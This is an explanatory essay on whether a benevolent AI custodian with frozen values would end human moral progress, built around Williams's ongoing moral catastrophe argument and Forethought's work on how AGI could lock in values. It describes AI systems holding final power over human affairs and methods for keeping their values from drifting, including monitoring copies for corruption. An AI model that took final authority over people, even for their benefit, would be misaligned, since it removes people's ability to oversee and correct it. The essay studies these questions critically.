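# Benevolent AI custody, value lock-in and the end of human moral progress

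## The worry about a good custodian whose values never change

An AI custodian is one or more AI systems that hold final power over human affairs and use it to look after people. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss the idea because a capable enough AI might gain such power, and its makers would then have to decide what it should value. Much of their work concerns the danger that the AI won't turn out as its makers intended. A smaller line of thought, more than twenty years old, concerns a custodian that does turn out as intended. If its values never change, people may lose the chance to discover that some of those values were badly mistaken.

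In the scenario, people are safe, rich and free in most of the ways they care about. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, describes a similar world, which it calls "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion very happy people live on Earth or beyond it and can do nearly anything they like if it harms nobody else. Science advances, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Forethought's sketch has no ruler, but the scenario here adds an AI custodian that keeps the peace and has the last word on what people may do. The custodian is benevolent only in the sense that it acts on values that well-informed people today would call good, so it can still be wrong about something important. Its values are also frozen, so no argument or experience will lead it to revise them.

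Forethought uses its utopia to argue that a world everyone likes could contain a grave moral flaw. For example, humans might own digital beings (minds that run on computers) as they own software now. The digital beings might enjoy their work and hardly suffer, so the world would still fit the description, yet owning them might be wrong in itself. A kind and efficient custodian whose values were frozen, and who treated such minds as property, would keep protecting that wrong for as long as the custodian existed.

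Frozen values are the strongest form of value lock-in. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* gives the plainest definition of the term, the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a looser definition from the researchers Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. By this definition, global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before it, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave that set. Their values can still change within the set, and leaving it need not be impossible. Forethought counts rulers who could change their minds but won't as a central case. Open-ended values, by contrast, include a method for their own revision, such as a commitment to act on the conclusions of better reflection.

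### Two neighbouring worries

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a hostile one may kill or subjugate them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats rogue AI as its own category and answers the complaint about fixed values separately. It grants that society today has moral failures that nobody should want powerful AI to perpetuate, but holds that this is no reason to neglect control, since nothing of value can exist in the future unless life survives. In the custodian scenario, the engineers have already solved the control problem, and the worry is about what they intended the AI to do.

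The custodian here respects liberty and every other value people recognise today, so nobody in its care can point to what it lacks. The failure is easier to see in the story *With Folded Hands*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) recalls in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early paper on what a powerful AI should aim at. The robots in that story protect human life and prevent pain but care nothing for liberty, and the people can say at once what is missing.

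Powerlessness is a separate worry from the loss of moral discovery. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, ask whether people would want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", with machines so good at setting limits that nobody notices the fences. Their concern is autonomy, and it would stand even if the machines were right about everything, though they concede that losing some freedoms, such as the freedom to keep slaves, is a sign of progress. The worry about lost discovery applies only if the custodian is wrong about something, but it then applies even to people who are content to be governed. For that worry, a power to dismiss or overrule the custodian matters only as one way for a moral discovery to take effect.

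### A custodian from ancient Greece

The standard illustration comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They imagine that Archimedes of Syracuse, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC, had built a long-lasting thinking machine whose morality was permanently fixed as the Greek morality of his time. They think it might prove a very great tragedy to build a mind that does not change in the very respects in which human ethics seems to have been changing in a particular direction.

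Suppose that Archimedes succeeded and that his machine is still in charge. It feeds the hungry and heals the sick, but it also protects slavery, which the Greeks thought acceptable. It very probably keeps women subordinate and treats prisoners of war harshly. Forethought lists both among the wrongs that have been common since the rise of agriculture, and says that even the victims often did not see them as wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests that the Greeks would have programmed in glorious death in combat, so the custodian would have had to keep some wars going for people's benefit.

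Slavery might have ended even under an AI custodian whose values never changed. Aristotle wrote that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves, and an essay from the Stanford Humanities Center takes this to be the only condition under which he could conceive of an end to Greek slavery. A custodian might have supplied such tools, and slavery could then have died out because it was no longer useful. But the belief that one person may own another would have survived, and people could have acted on it again when owning others became convenient. The new tools also would not have given anyone a reason to treat women as equals.

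The Greek custodian would also have judged slavery's later opponents mistaken. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a critical discussion of a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, names several of them. Benjamin Lay was a Quaker agitator; Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano were former slaves who wrote against the trade; William Wilberforce campaigned in the British Parliament; Toussaint Louverture led the revolution in what became Haiti. The custodian would have thought Lay and Equiano confused about who owes what to whom, and would have seen Louverture's revolution as a breach of order and suppressed it. MacAskill gives most of the credit for abolition to moral campaigners, and Crooked Timber objects that this neglects revolution, war and the money that bought off slaveowners. Whoever is right, a custodian with final authority can block all of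 these routes to abolition.

The machine need not be stupid or cruel to oppose abolition. A mind with the Greek code would see abolition much as a decent person now sees a proposal to bring back slavery. Unstable values would not have helped either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the Greeks could not have improved their ethics by rolling dice, because most random changes to a moral code are foolish or meaningless. Archimedes would have had to use only his own moral expertise to build a machine that could recognise at least some of today's ethics as progress and not mere instability.

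Locking in even fairly recent values could have preserved serious moral errors. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A custodian with the values of the best reformers of 1800 might therefore have ended slavery but kept that prejudice permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues give a more recent example, the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with an AI trained on the attitudes of the time.

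Nobody knows what the equivalent would be today, and the published guesses are deliberately odd. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations may regard some practices that are normal now as crimes, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school or buying mass-manufactured tools. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that compulsory schooling may one day count as child abuse, or that letting children leave school at eighteen may. These two possibilities conflict, which illustrates how little anyone can tell in advance.

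### What exactly is frozen

"Frozen values" can mean the custodian's own values, the rules it enforces, or the values of the people in its care. Each can stay fixed while the others change.

Archimedes' machine might operate forever on the principle that some people may own others, while rewriting the law of slavery in every generation as trades and cities changed. Its subjects would still be free to think for themselves. A philosopher in Syracuse could work out that slavery is an abomination, teach this to thousands and win every public debate, but the slaves would remain slaves because the discovery would not change the machine's values.

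Rules can stay fixed without a single set of values behind them. Forethought describes a constitution that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) enforces indefinitely. To prevent its interpretation from slowly changing, its keepers periodically reload the original system and have it check its successors against the original meaning. The same method would work for a treaty between two countries. The terms would bind both governments even though they might begin with different values and later change their minds.

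People's values can become fixed even if their ruler's values do not. According to Forethought, people will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AI beings they create and, with enough technical skill, those of their own children. One generation could then entrench its morality in the next. Adults might also fix their own values. A zealot, for example, could make a religious conviction immune to evidence. A custodian whose values can still change might then conclude that slavery is wrong while ruling a population that could never agree.

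The worry about custody mainly concerns the custodian's own values. A custodian with the last word can usually change the rules and choose whether to shape people's minds, but people without power over it cannot shape its mind.

### The argument in five premises

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs and practices. *ProgressGym* (2024), a framework for testing AI systems against the history of human values, gives the abolition of slavery as its example. Much of what people call moral progress has widened the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they think matter morally. Enslaved people were once outside this circle or at its edge, as animals are now and digital minds may be in the future.

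Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery was wrong in Syracuse even if every Syracusan, including the slaves, approved of it. Many people also believe that we can discover such truths through reflection and reasoning, much as we do in science and mathematics. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes this view without endorsing it. Anti-realists deny that there are such independent moral truths. They can still call a value mistaken if they mean that its holders would give it up if they knew more and thought about it for longer.

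With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The best values that people now hold probably contain grave errors.
2. An AI custodian could keep those values fixed for a very long time.
3. If values stayed open, people would tend to find the errors and correct them.
4. A custodian with frozen values would not correct the errors itself.
5. The expected gain from keeping values open exceeds the risks of doing so.

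Conclusion: people should not give final power to a custodian with frozen values, even if those values are the best now available.

The conclusion applies only to custody that freezes values. It does not apply to a custodian with open-ended values, or to one that fixes a few rules for a limited time.

In premise 1, a grave error is one that leads to a moral catastrophe, which the philosopher Evan Williams defines as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. Williams argues that such a catastrophe is probably under way, given the record of past societies and the number of ways a society can go wrong. Premise 2 depends on whether machines can preserve and enforce a set of goals more reliably than human institutions ever have.

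The Greek example alone does not establish Premise 3. Readers today already side with the abolitionists, so they easily see the end of slavery as a discovery. Premise 3 requires that people generally tend to find moral errors, including ones nobody has noticed yet, and that they act on what they find.

A custodian with fixed values can still reach new verdicts when it learns new facts, so premise 4 is not true by definition, though it first appears to be. Suppose that Archimedes' code had permitted slavery only for people incapable of governing themselves. A custodian that held to this principle and studied the slaves honestly would have freed them all without changing its values. So premise 4 has to mean that some grave errors lie in the values themselves and that better information cannot correct them.

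A rough inequality shows how the premises bear on one another. Let *p* be the probability that the custodian's values contain a grave error, and *L* the total loss if that error stands for as long as the custodian rules. Let *q* be the chance that people with open values would correct it, and *c* the chance that the frozen custodian would correct it anyway. Let *R* be the expected loss from whatever harm openness lets in, that is, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up. Openness is then the better bet when

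*p* × (*q* − *c*) × *L* > *R*

Premise 1 makes *p* high, premise 2 makes *L* enormous, premise 3 raises *q*, and premise 4 keeps *c* low. Premise 5 is the inequality, and it does not follow from the other four because *R* might be enormous too. Values that can improve can also drift, meaning change for no good reason, and an open world may drift into something worse than anything its founders would have locked in. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI goals to change as people identify moral mistakes, but they also want to avoid unintended drift in those goals, which they call a serious mistake.

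## Whether we are committing grave wrongs without knowing it

Premise 1 is hard to test, since nobody can list errors that nobody has noticed. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) avoids this problem by arguing that a grave wrong is probably under way without saying which it is. He makes this claim about liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular.

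He separates moral catastrophes from material ones. Slavery was a material catastrophe for the slaves, who lost their freedom, and a moral catastrophe for the society that kept them, whose members lost what he calls their moral admirability. His definition of a moral catastrophe has three conditions. The wrong must be serious, with harm closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience. It must be large in scale, which rules out a single wrongful execution. Responsibility for it must also be shared, and he counts Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves had made among those responsible for slavery.

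### The argument from past societies

Williams first argues by induction from history. He thinks every earlier society probably did at least one of the following: systematically oppress people by race, sex, religion or birth; fight needless wars or exploit foreigners; or routinely torture criminals, witnesses or prisoners of war. He suspects that many of these people were sincere. Crusaders and conquistadors killed in the name of a God they called just. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. People today are in the same position, so they probably have blind spots too.

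How far this supports premise 1 depends on why earlier societies went wrong. If slaveholders knew that slavery was wrong and kept slaves for the money, their conduct was at fault, not their values, and a custodian that acted on the values they professed would have freed the slaves. Williams thinks past wrongdoers were sincere, but he says that he is no historian and that this is largely his own impression. Forethought agrees, attributing slavery, the subjection of women and similar arrangements to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. But greed and sincerity are hard to distinguish, because people find it easy to believe in a moral code they profit from.

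Factual mistakes also complicate the record. Williams compares an anti-Semite who thinks that Jews deserve death for rejecting Jesus with one who believes that they belong to a conspiracy against civilisation. He regards both as engaged in the same catastrophe, which seems right as a judgement on the two men. But a custodian with frozen values could correct the second mistake by learning that there was no conspiracy, while no fact would correct the first. Premise 1 concerns errors in values, so only part of the history that Williams cites supports it.

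### Counting the ways to be wrong

In his other argument, which does not rely on history, Williams asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have succeeded and society is organised exactly as they think best. This is close to what a benevolent custodian would provide. He thinks a moral catastrophe would probably still be going on, because a society can go badly wrong in so many ways.

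People could be mistaken about who has moral standing, or about what treatment is healthy for those who have it. They could also be mistaken about duties other than avoiding harm. For example, more than 800,000 American couples divorce each year, breaking a solemn promise, which would be a grave matter if keeping promises were as important as not hurting people. People could also be wrong about how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to punish, and how much they owe to the distant poor and to later generations. Williams looks for errors that seriously victimise around a million people a year, roughly the number of Jews killed in each year of the Holocaust, or that are comparably bad.

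We can often err in opposite directions on the same question. If human foetuses have the same right to life as adults, then by the time Williams wrote, the United States had tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year for four decades. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has a hundredth as much of it as a person, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is comparable to killing a million people. If neither foetuses nor animals matter, then American culture may be wrongly pressuring a million or so women a year to carry accidental pregnancies to term and rearrange their lives around the child.

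Williams then considers someone who is 95% confident of each of fifteen propositions, such as "legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe" and "the high rate of imprisonment is not a moral catastrophe". If the propositions are independent, that person's confidence that all of them are true should be 0.95^15, or about 46%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 54%, even though each one looks unlikely on its own.

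The result depends heavily on how the possible errors are related.

| Relation between the fifteen possible errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| Perfect correlation (all occur or none does) | 5% |
| Independence | 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54% |
| Mutual exclusion (at most one can occur) | 15 × 5% = 75% |

Possible moral errors cannot all be perfectly correlated if the list includes opposites, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. It is also implausible that they are all mutually exclusive, since a society can be wrong about prisons and animals at once. Independence is closer to the truth, but moral errors can share a cause. For example, a society that cares too little about outsiders may fail animals, prisoners and the foreign poor.

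A moderate positive correlation between the errors is the most plausible assumption, and it lowers the chance that at least one is real. Suppose there is a 20% chance that present moral thinking has some general flaw. If it does, each of the fifteen errors has a 21% chance of being real, and otherwise each has a 1% chance. The average for each error is still 5%, but the chance of at least one is about 31%. Williams points out that many of the possible errors exclude one another, which raises the chance slightly. If fourteen of the fifteen formed seven opposing pairs and everything else were independent, the total would rise only from 54% to 55%. Opposing errors have a larger effect by adding to the number of possible errors.

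Williams calls his inputs very conservative. He expects a full list to have far more than fifteen entries, some with a probability well above 5%. Surveys of philosophers give some support for the higher probabilities. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers a hundred questions, including whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both animals and animal products is permissible, while 26% leaned towards vegetarianism, the view that eating animals is wrong but eating products such as milk is not. The share of philosophers who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, and someone can think that eating meat is wrong without thinking it a catastrophe. Still, 5% looks low for a charge that so many philosophers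 accept. If that entry rises to 26% and the other fourteen stay at 5%, with all fifteen independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 64%.

A sceptic can reply that all these numbers are invented. People are poor at judging small probabilities and seldom give estimates below a few per cent, so asking them about enough separate evils can produce an alarming total. If fifteen independent errors each have a probability of 1% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one is only 14%, and it takes sixty-nine of them to pass one half. Some of Williams's entries also depend on facts, such as what upbringing is good for children, and a custodian with frozen values could correct those. If that removes a third of the list, the remaining ten errors at 5% each give a 40% chance of at least one.

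The sceptic is right that the calculation does not measure the chance of a grave error. It does show that confidence in each value does not justify the same confidence in the whole set, and a custodian with frozen values would fix the whole set at once. "Probably" in premise 1 is a little strong on these inputs. But the inequality that sums up the case for openness can hold even when the chance of a grave error is well below one half, if the loss from a permanent error is large enough.

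### Grave errors in a world that everyone likes

Williams wrote about present societies. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for Forethought by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, extends his argument to futures that are rich, free and happy. They keep the term "moral catastrophe" but use it mainly for loss of value rather than wrongdoing. The loss must be large, but responsibility for it need not be widespread. A world that is far worse than it could have been can therefore be a catastrophe in this sense even if nobody in it has done anything wrong.

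They begin by observing that most moral outlooks already condemn the present world. Many religious believers think that most people follow the wrong faith or none, opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists object to extreme inequality and the alienation of workers. Environmentalists and people who care as much about foreigners as about their compatriots have other objections. These outlooks conflict, so they can't all be right. But the present world is not a catastrophe only if every one of them is wrong in its main complaint.

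Moorhouse and MacAskill then challenge "easygoing liberalism", their name for the view that material plenty and personal freedom are basically enough for a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best future people could feasibly achieve. Their common-sense utopia satisfies this view, and they look for flaws that such a world could still have.

Some of those flaws concern digital beings. Owning them may be wrong, and they might live far worse lives than they could have had, even if they never suffered. If death is bad in itself, shutting down digital minds at the end of each task would do harm on an enormous scale. Treating digital beings generously also carries risks. If they had the vote and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon control most of what society does, and anything distinctively valuable in human ways of living might disappear.

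Writers on the welfare of present and near-future AI systems describe the same two-sided risk. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that people could mistake a mere object for a subject or the reverse, and notes that they could one day use more AI systems than they now use animals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that the possibility of wellbeing in AI systems puts people "in danger of gravely immoral action". It adds that the uncertainty may be permanent, because people may never learn whether wellbeing requires consciousness or whether an AI can feel pleasure. This possibility both supports and weakens the argument about custody, because it makes a grave error more likely but makes people with open values less likely ever to find it.

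Another set of flaws concerns wellbeing. Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Others think that it depends on getting what one wants, or on goods such as knowledge and friendship as well as on feeling good. The disagreement hardly matters in practice today, because money, health and education help people on all three accounts. But a civilisation that can design new kinds of mind could create beings whose lives are good on one account and poor on another, such as "happiness machines" that live in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist might think this future superb, while someone who values knowledge and friendship might think it nearly worthless. If the hedonist is right, however, a future of rich human lives of striving and achievement could be a tremendous waste. A custodian needs some account of what is good for the people it looks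 after, and the more capable it is, the further it will follow that account.

Population is harder still, because a custodian could not set a policy that satisfied both the total view and a critical-level view. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so a hundred billion happy people are a tiny achievement if a galaxy could have supported vastly more. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. Vast numbers of happy but very brief digital lives could then make the future worse than one with no one in it.

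To explain how one flaw could undo so much, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several factors. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02 because of the single low score. This is a toy model, and a critic would deny its assumption that the factors multiply. If they added up instead, one bad score among six would reduce the total by at most a sixth of its maximum.

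Not all of these examples support premise 1. A custodian that held the population at a hundred billion would not obviously have wronged anyone, so its policy might be a catastrophe by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition but not by Williams's. The treatment of digital minds is the stronger example, because if such minds matter morally and people own billions of them, the wrong would be serious, vast and widely shared. We also risk making a merely suboptimal future sound terrible. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren or hollow, since the present world with all its harm removed might be such a future.

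The essay's most useful point about custody is that everyone in these worlds could be content. Most people do not feel that a happy world is worse for being small, and future people might engineer their own and their children's preferences so that mediocre circumstances satisfied them. People's happiness would therefore be weak evidence that their custodian had good values.

### Reasons to doubt the premise

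A moral relativist will reject the whole inquiry, because if a society's moral views are the only standard, a society that lives by them can't be gravely wrong. Williams, who writes mainly for fellow moral realists, replies with an example. Some Nazis may have sincerely believed that they were improving the human condition, but he thinks their lives were still spectacular moral failures. Anti-realists can also accept that a society's values may be gravely wrong. As MacAskill notes in introducing the Forethought series, they can think instead of the preferences they would have after ideal reflection, and present values can fall short of those too.

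A subtler objection applies the induction to its own evidence. The Philosopher, in a list of problems for realists, asks how anyone can be sure that slavery was wrong when experience shows that moral opinions change in unforeseen ways. Williams has to trust present judgement to condemn the past, but he then asks readers to distrust it. The objection is weaker than it seems. Either people today are right about slavery, in which case past societies were gravely wrong and the induction has its evidence, or they are wrong about it and present values already contain a very large error.

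Other philosophers accept that there are moral truths but think that blameless ignorance excuses people who act against them. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate*, uses an example to explain the reasoning of her opponent Gideon Rosen. Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, believing that it is sugar. If she is not to blame for her mistake, she does not seem to be to blame for poisoning him. Rosen generalizes that someone who does wrong from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement about blameless mistakes of fact such as Anne's.

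Philosophers disagree about whether ignorance of morality itself excuses wrongdoing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* explains, Rosen and others think a person deserves blame only if she believes her act is wrong. Harman thinks she need only know about the features that make it wrong. On Harman's view, a slaveholder who knew he was holding people by force could deserve blame even if he saw nothing wrong in it.

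If Rosen is right, some of Williams's catastrophes may lack the shared responsibility that his definition requires. But the victims would be no better off. The worry about custody is that a locked-in moral error would harm people for as long as the custodian rules, whether or not its makers have an excuse. They would have little excuse anyway, because they would have chosen to rule out correction after others had told them that they were probably wrong about something.

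Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) calls it the height of arrogance to assume that the present generation's moral understanding is complete. Williams argues that people free of serious moral error would probably have been raised by people who made very few such errors, but his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

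Earlier societies mostly lacked universal suffrage, a free press and modern science, and the people they wronged usually had no way to be heard. Societies with these safeguards may commit fewer grave wrongs, so it is reasonable to give the inductive argument from past wrongs less weight. But the safeguards mainly protect those who can speak up for themselves, and leave out animals, future generations and perhaps digital minds. They also depend on people being able to challenge what their rulers value, and no such challenge would change an AI custodian with frozen values.

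The objection that past wrongs usually had critics at the time is harder to answer. In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied the end of duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade. People had known the arguments against each practice well before it ended, and, in words that Barnes & Noble's review of *The Honor Code* quotes, they were not "bowled over by new moral arguments". Appiah has since proposed three signs of a practice that later generations will condemn, which the blog Lake Chalice, in *Coming Condemnation US Prison System* (2012), puts roughly as follows:

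- The arguments against the practice have been around for some time, and nobody has refuted them.
- Its defenders mostly appeal to convenience, necessity or tradition, not to its being right.
- It continues because people do not think about it much.

*The Future Of Morality* (The Dish, 2010) lists Appiah's candidates for grave wrongs as industrial meat production, the prison system, the treatment of the elderly and the abuse of the environment. If he is right, people can spot most grave wrongs in advance, and wrongs that no one sees may be rare.

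His example of prisons strengthens the objection. In the Big Think interview *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, he said that the United States had 4% of the world's population and a quarter of its prisoners, and that going to prison there raised a person's risk of rape, tuberculosis and HIV. He thought this was uncontroversially appalling, but that Americans were not paying attention, just as many people in eighteenth-century Britain did not think about conditions in the holds of slave ships. A benevolent custodian would pay attention, and it could reform the prisons by acting on values that Americans already hold. Where a wrong comes from neglect, a custodian with fixed values might end it faster than an open society would.

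But a custodian would not necessarily adopt the critics' view. A benevolent custodian acts on values that well-informed people call good, and such people have often been wrong about what is good. *Robert Bernasconi and the challenges of a Critical Philosophy of Race* describes how almost none of the canonical modern philosophers were at the forefront of the fight against slavery. A custodian built in 1700 in consultation with the most respected moral thinkers might well have made slavery permanent while its opponents were still writing against it. Critics can also wait a very long time to prevail. The Indian emperor Ashoka issued an edict against slaughtering animals in the third century BC, and most of the world still eats meat.

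The historical record is also a biased sample. It contains only wrongs that somebody eventually noticed, so we should expect those wrongs to have had critics. Williams describes a possible wrong that he thinks most readers will never have considered. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, might let a dominant mind in one half give orders to a subordinate mind in the other, rather than uniting the halves into one mind. In that case, some 300 million subordinate minds in America would be slaves. This is very unlikely to be true, but the scientific evidence that prompted the idea had been in print for decades.

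Premise 1 requires only that the values informed people now broadly share contain an error, which a dissenting minority may already be pointing out. It does not depend on errors that nobody suspects, which may well be rare, as the objection suggests.

### What a society can do about an unknown wrong

Williams thinks people can sometimes hedge against a possible wrong, for instance by giving up meat in case animals matter, but he gives three reasons why hedging can't deal with moral catastrophe in general. Many questions have no safe side. A country may be wrong to fight so many foreign wars, or wrong not to fight more of them to rescue people from tyrants. Hedging against one possible wrong also uses up resources needed against another. And nobody can hedge against an error they have not thought of. All three reasons apply to a custodian whose makers tell it to avoid anything that might be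 a grave wrong and then freeze that policy. It would guard only against the dangers its makers had listed.

Williams recommends two general remedies instead. The first is faster intellectual progress, in science as well as in ethics. Suppose a philosopher knows that killing self-aware beings without need is wrong, a scientist knows that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer knows that some fishing nets kill dolphins and is already designing a safer one. Dolphins will keep dying until someone combines these facts and the conclusion reaches the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate them. Williams thinks this kind of progress is worth sacrifices on the scale of a war, because people have fought wars to end comparable evils.

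Under custody with frozen values, most of that chain could remain intact. The custodian might fund the research, let everyone read it, and even act on it if the discovery were a new fact about dolphins. But if the discovery were that self-aware beings matter in a way its values did not recognise, the chain would break at the last link, because the only party with the power to change the rules could hear the argument but would never accept it.

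The other remedy is a society flexible enough to act soon after it learns that it has been wrong. If Americans decided that they had to stop eating animals, half a million meat workers would need new jobs, and farmers would have to replant their fields. Williams therefore wants societies to save for moral emergencies as they stockpile for military ones. Flexibility also depends on politics, so he warns against despotic governments that aim only to stay in power and basic laws that are too hard to amend. A custodian could make its people the richest in history, well able to retrain workers and compensate victims, but they would lack a government that could decide to carry out a great moral reform.

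*Philosophical Disquisitions* objects that both remedies have dangers. A free market in moral ideas may spread bad ones if people are biased towards certain errors, and a society that can change quickly can follow a moral revolutionary into disaster. Constitutions entrench some values partly to prevent this. If people could be wrong in any direction, *Philosophical Disquisitions* argues, they may do better to hold on to the few principles they are surest of, such as the priority of reducing suffering. Williams concedes part of the point, since some measures taken for the sake of progress might need undoing later, though an open society can at least try to undo them.

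## How an AI custodian could hold values fixed

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever, but none has managed it. According to Premise 2, an AI custodian could make such arrangements last far longer. The fullest case for this is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument assumes AI of only about human level.

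### Three definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that how hard a change is depends on who is supposed to make it. For example, if a ruler could free every slave by signing a decree but never will, change is impossible for the slaves and easy for the ruler. We can't tell whether Ord's definition applies without deciding whose options count. An AI ruler built to dislike the change is a harder case, because it is able to sign the decree in one sense but not in another.

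Their own definition of lock-in requires only that the long-run future of some feature of the world, such as its values, has become much less uncertain. They measure this uncertainty from the standpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. If nearly all the civilisations with such a ruler go on keeping slaves, slavery is locked in, even if the ruler could in theory end it.

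This definition does worse with a society that has debated its values for ten thousand years and still welcomes new arguments, but will probably not change its mind because it has already heard nearly all the good ones. Its values are not locked in on Ord's definition, since its members could change them at any time, but they are on the other definition. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot distinguish this society from one that rashly fixed its values on somebody's first guess.

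MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward and prefers "persistent path-dependence" in his Forethought essay. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if history could easily have gone another way, and if the effect lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime and predictably changes how good the future is. The stubborn ruler counts if somebody else might easily have come to power. The reflective society counts only if a different starting point would have led it to different values, because if every society that thinks for long enough reaches the same conclusions, its values do not depend on its path.

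Premise 2 requires something narrower than any of these definitions, namely a custodian that has frozen values and that nobody can replace. The reflective society does not meet this condition, even if its values never change again.

### Storing the values

A written code is a poor way to store values because it may not cover new questions. The Bible, for example, contains no instructions about thinking machines, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it for any. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the values in a mind instead. This could be a detailed digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing hard cases with the people whose values it is meant to keep. The institution would ask the stored mind when a new question came up. If Archimedes had been able to do this, his machine could have asked a Greek mind of his time about owning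 digital beings instead of guessing the answer.

A stored mind is a very long string of binary digits, and computer hardware occasionally flips one of them. The remedy is to keep several copies of each digit and regularly reset them all to whatever the majority shows. In an online discussion of the paper, also called *AGI and Lock-In*, a commenter named Trammell asked what a billion years of this would cost. Finnveden worked out an answer from the failure rate of ordinary computer memory:

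- With one copy, a given digit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving the billion years intact.
- With three copies and a daily reset, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up about a million errors.
- With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without any error.

Earthquakes and accidents can destroy a whole site, so Finnveden added four more sites. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing on any day, and staff restore it within a day, the chance that at least one is always working is about 99.96%. Five copies at five sites take 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that gave up so much of its storage would lose out to its rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files need this many copies, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. His calculation also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity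 and replaces old machines.

### Keeping the values from drifting

Even if its original values are stored perfectly, an AI custodian has to keep learning about the world, and learning may change what it wants. If it kept its goals in a separate file that the rest of its thinking never changed, its makers would only have to preserve the file. Human values seem instead to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experience shifts them. Finnveden and colleagues allow that AGI may be similar, so they describe an institution that could keep its values even if those of its individual AI systems sometimes drifted.

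For any important or unfamiliar decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, whose values have had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. Because the order in which a copy hears the arguments can affect its conclusion, the institution briefs several copies in different ways and lets them compare their conclusions. The systems that do the everyday work aim to do what this process would recommend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a cruder method, in which a regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with new copies of one perfectly loyal snapshot.

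Some jobs take years, so the systems doing them could not be reset every night. Less experienced copies would supervise these systems and approve each new design or idea. The copies could also test the systems in simulated crises and, if the tools became good enough, inspect their thoughts directly. One test for drift is to give a less-informed copy an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy now wants. If the less-informed copy is sure that the other has abandoned a rule that the less-informed copy never wanted broken, the institution treats the better-informed copy as corrupted.

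In Syracuse, this test would flag a moral discovery as reliably as a fault. Suppose one copy of the Greek mind spent a century studying the lives of slaves and concluded that nobody may own another person. A copy without that study would hear the summary and raise the alarm. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes nobody wants, and they hope many institutions would choose to allow changes that come from reflection.

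Copies can also vote. Suppose that three copies judge a question, that each has a 1% chance of misjudging what the original values require, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 0.03%, or one question in 3,400 instead of one in 100.

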